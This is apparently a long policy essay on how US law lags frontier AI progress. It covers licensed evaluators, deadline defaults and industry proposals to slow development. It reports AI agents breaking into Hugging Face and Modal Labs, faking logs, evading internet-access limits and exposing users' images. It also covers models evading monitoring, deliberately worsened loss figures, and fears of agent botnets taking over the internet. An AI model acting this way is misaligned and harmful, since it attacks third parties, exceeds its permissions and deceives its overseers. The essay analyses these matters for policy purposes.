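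Anthropic's June proposal was stricter than OpenAI's and would have let the government block or reverse a release. Khan thinks OpenAI's mix of disclosure and liability after the fact could work for ordinary harms. It is weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo the damage.

A test at release can also come too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so a test required only before release would not have stopped them. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, the House proposal of November 2026, would require checks before broad internal use too. But developers update models constantly, and testing every version would multiply the work. Lawmakers would have to decide how large a change requires a new evaluation, which is much like the problem of choosing a compute threshold.

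### Licensed private evaluators

If the government cannot hire enough testers, it could license private ones. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such a system in 2019 and called it "regulatory markets". The government sets an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed firms work out how to test for that outcome and what developers must do to meet it. Each developer has to hire one of these firms and stay in good standing with it.

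The system shortens implementation time because an evaluator can change its methods without a rulemaking. Competition is essential to Hadfield's version because nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well, and firms competing for customers would have a reason to invest in finding out.

Evaluators would also have a reason to be lenient, because the developers they judge would be their customers. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments. The pressure could be stronger in AI because Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator that offended one would lose about a fifth of its possible customers. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

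Hadfield's answer is that a firm which fails to deliver the government's outcomes loses its licence, and with it the whole business. Whether this works depends on how often the government would notice. Let g be the yearly profit from being lenient, V the value of the licence, and q the yearly chance of losing it for leniency. Being lenient pays when:

g > q × V

If an evaluator gains $10 million a year from leniency and would lose a licence worth $100 million if caught, the government needs at least a 10% chance of catching it each year to deter it. For self-driving cars, the government could detect lenient evaluators by counting accidents. But biological attacks are so rare that a careless evaluator and a careful one might have identical records for decades. Officials would have to judge the evaluators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise they were trying to hire from outside.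 Hadfield concedes that overseeing the evaluators would not be easy, but expects it to be easier than regulating developers directly.

Under the SAFE AI Act outline, the government would assign testers, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. This would remove most of the testers' incentive to be lenient, but also much of the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. Khan raises the simpler possibility that the government could do the testing itself, since private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, and there are only about five developers.

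Legislators have taken up the idea in very different strengths:

| Place | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Law signed in April 2026 | Orders a study of licensed evaluators |
| Connecticut | Bill passed in 2026 | Creates a voluntary pilot scheme |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have outside audits |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Set criteria for evaluators and create a register of auditors |
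| Congress | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Would have CAISI license evaluators for the largest developers |

In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only American AI law that required third-party audits. Under the federal draft, an evaluator that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could go to court, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for the model and sponsored evaluator legislation in California. In the version it prefers, developers opt in and gain a mark of trust and more legal certainty. A voluntary scheme will attract careful companies before those with the most to hide.

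California's timetable shows how slowly a new profession starts. The state has until 1 January 2029 to open its register of auditors, almost 28 months after Newsom signed the law. That is enough time for AI time horizons to double about seven times. Newsom has since ordered agencies to speed this up. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the state was creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready. That is true, but waiting for those standards caused problems in Europe.

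### Regulators that use AI

AI might also help officials work faster. Nick Caputo, whose 2025 paper covered compute thresholds, has since argued that advanced AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and keep records, and could make their decisions easier for outsiders to inspect. A model could draft the economic analysis for a rule or sort thousands of public comments in an afternoon. Agencies often spend longer preparing a proposal than on all the later steps, so AI could save a lot of implementation time.

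In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) replies that Caputo explains how an agency could produce more but does not ask what its officials want to produce. If officials settle a question in private and justify it afterwards, Broughel argues, AI will make the justification look better. GAO's finding that a rule's speed depends on management priorities gives this argument some support, since a faster drafting tool does not help much when no senior official wants the rule finished.

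AI could also damage the comment process. Writing a detailed comment used to cost money, so an agency could assume the sender had something at stake. Now anyone can generate one. Even before such tools were common, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated. Broughel fears that agencies will start to discount all comments, including those from people who know something. That would be a loss, because almost all of the 52 government offices GAO surveyed said comments had led to substantive changes in their rules.

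Caputo accepts that incentives matter and that legal reforms are probably necessary, but thinks Congress, courts and the public could use the same technology to check what agencies do. That seems plausible for courts, which can order an agency to explain itself, but less so for voters, who can show that an explanation is poor and still have no way to change the decision.

Companies could automate compliance as well. A developer's systems might check its records against a new rule and prepare the required reports within hours, so legislators could allow less time between adopting a rule and enforcing it. But models that keep records about themselves could falsify them, as the faked logs in the Hugging Face attack showed. Automated reporting would need records that the models cannot alter and that people sometimes check.

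### Kornbluh's plan for faster democratic control

Kornbluh combined several of these designs in November 2026. Congress would write clear duties into the statute, such as keeping a working off switch. Companies would have to prove to independent testers that their models met safety standards. An expert agency with its own source of funding would run the system. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce it, so enforcement would not depend on one administration's willingness to act.

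For the technical details, Kornbluh points to a framework from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. It would give national security and scientific agencies six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, similar to laboratory biosafety levels. Six months is one and a half doublings, but it is very fast for a government. CISA missed a far longer deadline for its rule on reporting cyberattacks.

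Kornbluh's most useful idea addresses that failure by having default rules take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from putting untreated waste in landfills, category by category, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by fixed dates. The agency set standards for the last group in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. Both industry and the agency had reasons to finish, because industry opposed the ban and the agency wanted to avoid the resulting chaos. OpenAI's testing proposal has the opposite default, since the company goes ahead when the agency is late.

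It is hard to choose a default for AI that will still make sense when it applies. A ban on releasing untested models above a certain size would need more updating than a ban on dumping waste, because Congress would have to fix the size threshold in advance. The default can be crude, since it is meant to be avoided, but if it is too harsh, a later Congress will probably postpone it.

The choice of agency affects speed less than the deadlines do. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. The commission has deep expertise, but in 2024 Congress passed a law partly to make it license reactors faster. Formal independence also protects agencies less than it once did, because the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. In response, Kornbluh proposes mandatory duties that outsiders can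 enforce in court, while Thomas proposes relying on a private board whose members the president cannot remove.

Congress would still have to pass the first statute, and none of these designs would speed that up. California may try several of them sooner. The November recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for state baseline standards, mandatory independent testing during training and before release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Hadfield was one of the advisers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

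Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, matches policies for robots to the delay that each would reduce. The same can be done for frontier models:

| Design | Delay it shortens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that an agency updates | Decision | Training methods improve faster than agencies revise rules |
| Rules for large developers | Decision | Cheaper followers escape |
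| Broad duties with outside standards | Decision | Late or weak standards lengthen implementation |
| Capability triggers | Decision | Developers gain by not looking, and tests are unreliable |
| Sunset and review clauses | Correction of a bad rule | Good rules can lapse, and reviews run late |
| Testing before release | Recognition | Depends on the evaluator's capacity |
| Licensed private evaluators | Implementation | Evaluators gain by being lenient |
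| AI used by regulators | Implementation | Officials' incentives stay the same |
| Default rules after missed deadlines | Implementation | Congress must choose a workable default in advance |

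## Proposals to slow AI development until government catches up

At today's pace, frontier models' time horizons double six times during a 24-month legal process. Adaptable rules aim to shorten that process, while a slowdown would reduce the number of doublings that occur during it. If progress ran at half its current speed, time horizons would double three times in 24 months. Supporters in the AI industry usually call a slowdown "pacing the frontier".

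The proposals differ mainly in who decides:

| Form | Example from 2026 | How soon it can start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own pause | OpenAI's halt to frontier training | At once | Rivals carry on |
| An agreement among companies | Common limits tied to how well models predict text | Within weeks | Antitrust law, and no penalty for cheating |
| A government-ordered limit | The Sanders–Casar ban | After a new law | Suffers from the legal lag it is meant to offset |
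| An international agreement | A deal between the United States and China | Probably years | Each side must be able to check the other |

A government order would bind companies that do not want to slow down, but Congress would need to pass a law first. In the short run, a slowdown therefore depends on the companies' own choices.

### From the Hugging Face attack to a call for limits

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer paused. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

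The industry's view of a slowdown changed in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

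A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models. The number passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 within a week. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

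The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not ask any company to slow down. Its main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown.

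The many signatures from rival firms are good evidence that the concern inside the companies is real, but weaker evidence that the signatories acted independently of management, since Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Politicians also read more into the statement than it contained. For example, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it on 4 August while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)).

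OpenAI went further on its own, and by 18 August it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It was also slowing releases (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, 2026). But the training pause did not hold back finished models, and by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Later that month it stopped training and evaluating its strongest model, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A TechCrunch report, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), links this second pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent got round OpenAI's limits on internet access and used public chatbot services, exposing users' images.

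Altman also told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training would have freed some capacity, partly offsetting what OpenAI gave up.

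### Amodei's two essays

On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the fullest case for a slowdown by the head of a frontier developer. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast is Amodei's personal judgment, and the essay doesn't derive the figures.

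The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify compliance.

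In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a pause in training "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a federal law instead. It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

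The 14-day wait is more interesting than it looks. Suppose that all progress comes from using each model to build the next, and that this takes g days. The wait then cuts the speed of progress to:

g / (g + 14)

If each generation of AI takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait between generations would reduce the speed of progress to 90% of what it was. If AI could build its successor in 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed, and if it needed only one day, the wait would reduce the speed to 7%. A short fixed wait would therefore barely slow a company today but would slow it sharply in the situation Amodei fears most, when the company would also gain far more by breaking its promise to wait.

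### Whether worried companies can slow themselves down

David Sacks responded to the September warnings by saying that companies alarmed by their own products should slow down on their own. No law stops them, and Anthropic's delay shows that a company can do it. The July signatories had already given the usual reply, that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Its rivals would take its customers and keep advancing the frontier.

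Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows a made-up example, with what one company gains from each combination:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

The company gains more by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, each ends up with a payoff of 1, although both would have preferred 3. Talking doesn't solve this, because each company would still gain by breaking its word. An agreement needs a penalty for breaking it, which normally requires a government to enforce it.

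The game may be easier if company leaders mean what they say about the danger. If racing while the rival slows has a payoff of only 2, because it risks a disaster that would ruin the company too, then a company that trusts its rival to slow down will want to slow down as well. The obstacle is then mistrust, which embedded evaluators could reduce by letting each company know whether the others are keeping their promises.

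Sacks is right that companies can take precautions on their own when the sacrifice is small, but a six-week delay is little evidence of whether they could sustain a year-long one. Sacks also ignores that members of the public who would suffer from a cyberattack have no say in whether a company slows down voluntarily.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei admits in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work does not have to wait for one.

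On 18 September, less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers have a difficult case if they rely only on the public statements. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so they have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just similar statements in the same week. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would reduce competition.

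An actual agreement to slow down would face greater antitrust risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition leads to unsafe buildings. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. That case also shows why such agreements draw suspicion, since competitors who slow down together may be protecting their profits at the public's expense.

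A waiver might not require new legislation. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The federal disaster agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The president would have to find that there is a threat to national defence, which seems possible for cyber risks but would be hard to reconcile with Trump's description of the warnings as a "hoax". In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

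### Who would gain

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial races make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the companies they regulate, and a slowdown written by the leading company is an obvious candidate.

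The strength of Karpf's objection depends on the kind of limit. A limit on the rate of progress would keep the leading company ahead, since every company would advance at the same speed. A cap on capability would let slower companies catch up. Amodei's proposal limits the rate, so it is more open to the objection than a cap would be. Embedded evaluators address part of the objection, but only if someone other than the companies chooses and pays them.

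### China

Johnson rejected a moratorium in September because he expected it to give China the lead. Amodei shares the concern, but argues that a coordinated slowdown could provide more time without giving up the American lead. The available figures make that doubtful for a long slowdown. On AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but that is about two to six times as long as the lead. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would probably advance more slowly if those models did.

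In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows. Lifland therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insists on racing, Lifland thinks America should resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

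This proposal is at least consistent, since a country that wants a long slowdown needs its main rival to join. Its weak point is the opening pause, which would use up part of the lead over China before China had agreed to anything. Nolan reports that some experts favour a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than training runs.

Washington has so far done little to find out whether such a deal is possible. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

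### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any agreement also has to define what the companies should slow. A limit on training computation would miss efficiency gains, and a limit on releases would miss models that companies use internally, including the one that attacked Hugging Face. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that disclosed OpenAI's pretraining results on 22 November, Pachocki proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text.

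Suppose a model reads four tokens and, before seeing each one, assigns it a probability. These probabilities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, and their product is 1/16. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean, so here it is the fourth root of 16, or 2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is ln 2, about 0.69.

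Real tests use far more text, but the result is close to the level OpenAI is approaching. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the middle column converts them, assuming natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links it to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
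| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits on such measures. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the best model stood at 0.76 and the next limit were 0.70, developers would reach the limit in about five months at the 2026 rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain calculated, compared with almost three years at the 2022 to 2025 rate.

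On 30 November Altman and Brockman set out the broader aim of limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, with the limit rising as confidence in safety grew. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would protect cautious companies from losing ground, but they did not say who would enforce them and gave government no role.

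### What a perplexity limit would miss

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them.

A limit on loss could stop the weaker of two models first, because loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the company's o3, but it scores 137 on Anthropic's general capability index, while o3 scores 149.

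A developer could also cheat easily by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Companies normally try to do well on tests, but here they would gain by doing badly, and an evaluator would have to prove that a poor result was deliberate.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards, and it found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a badly chosen limit could make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

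Pachocki concedes that comparing companies is also difficult. Companies split text into tokens differently. If a rival's system divided the line in the example into five tokens and gave the whole line the same probability of 1/16, its perplexity would be the fifth root of 16, about 1.74. It would look better without predicting the text any better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used its own private code, so outsiders cannot check its results.

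In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz nevertheless defends perplexity as one indicator among several, useful for tracking one company's models over time even if nobody can use it to compare companies. He quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better guide than computation because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the recent acceleration. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Anyone setting a limit therefore could not tell in advance whether it fell just above or just below a dangerous ability.

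One estimate of how much a cap would achieve comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a capability index still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same is true of closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and companies under a cap would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

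Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These track the danger more closely than loss does, but all three depend on tests that models can increasingly recognise. Loss is harder for a model to manipulate but easier for its developer, so it makes sense to use both kinds of measure.

### How much time a slowdown would buy

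The next table compares AI progress at different speeds over three periods: a 24-month process, the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and the start of the EU's power to fine its developer, and the 56 months spent so far on the unfinished American cyber reporting rule. It assumes a doubling time of four months at full speed, and treats Ivanov's 52% as if it applied to time horizons.

| Speed of progress | Doublings in 24 months | In 44 months | In 56 months |
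|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| 52% (perplexity cap) | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A perplexity cap would help a good deal with a short statute. It would not be enough for a law that depends on years of rulemaking, because models would still be several generations newer than those legislators had studied by the time its duties took effect. Keeping the frontier within about one doubling of what legislators had studied would require slowing development by roughly five sixths for a 24-month law and nine tenths for one as slow as the EU's. Nobody in the industry has proposed a slowdown close to that size.

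Anthropic's six-week delay gains about a third of a doubling time, and only if its rivals wait too. Some of that gain may be lost later, because a company that stops training usually keeps buying chips and developing methods, and can catch up quickly when it resumes.

The companies' proposals also give a slowdown a different goal from the one lawmakers need. Pachocki would raise his limits when developers understood their models better, and Amodei wants the time mainly for alignment research, though he adds that it would allow more public debate. Under either plan, a slowdown could end on schedule with no new law in place. To use the time, Congress would have to decide which duties it wants to impose, write them into the statute rather than leave them to a long rulemaking, and pay for testers who can check both the models and compliance with the slowdown. CAISI's budget of about $10 million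 a year would not cover that testing.

The government has reasons to put off a mandatory slowdown. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors would feel a slowdown immediately, while the harm it prevented would be invisible. Trump can also veto a statutory limit until January 2029. By then, at today's pace, time horizons will have doubled about six more times, unless the companies slow down voluntarily.
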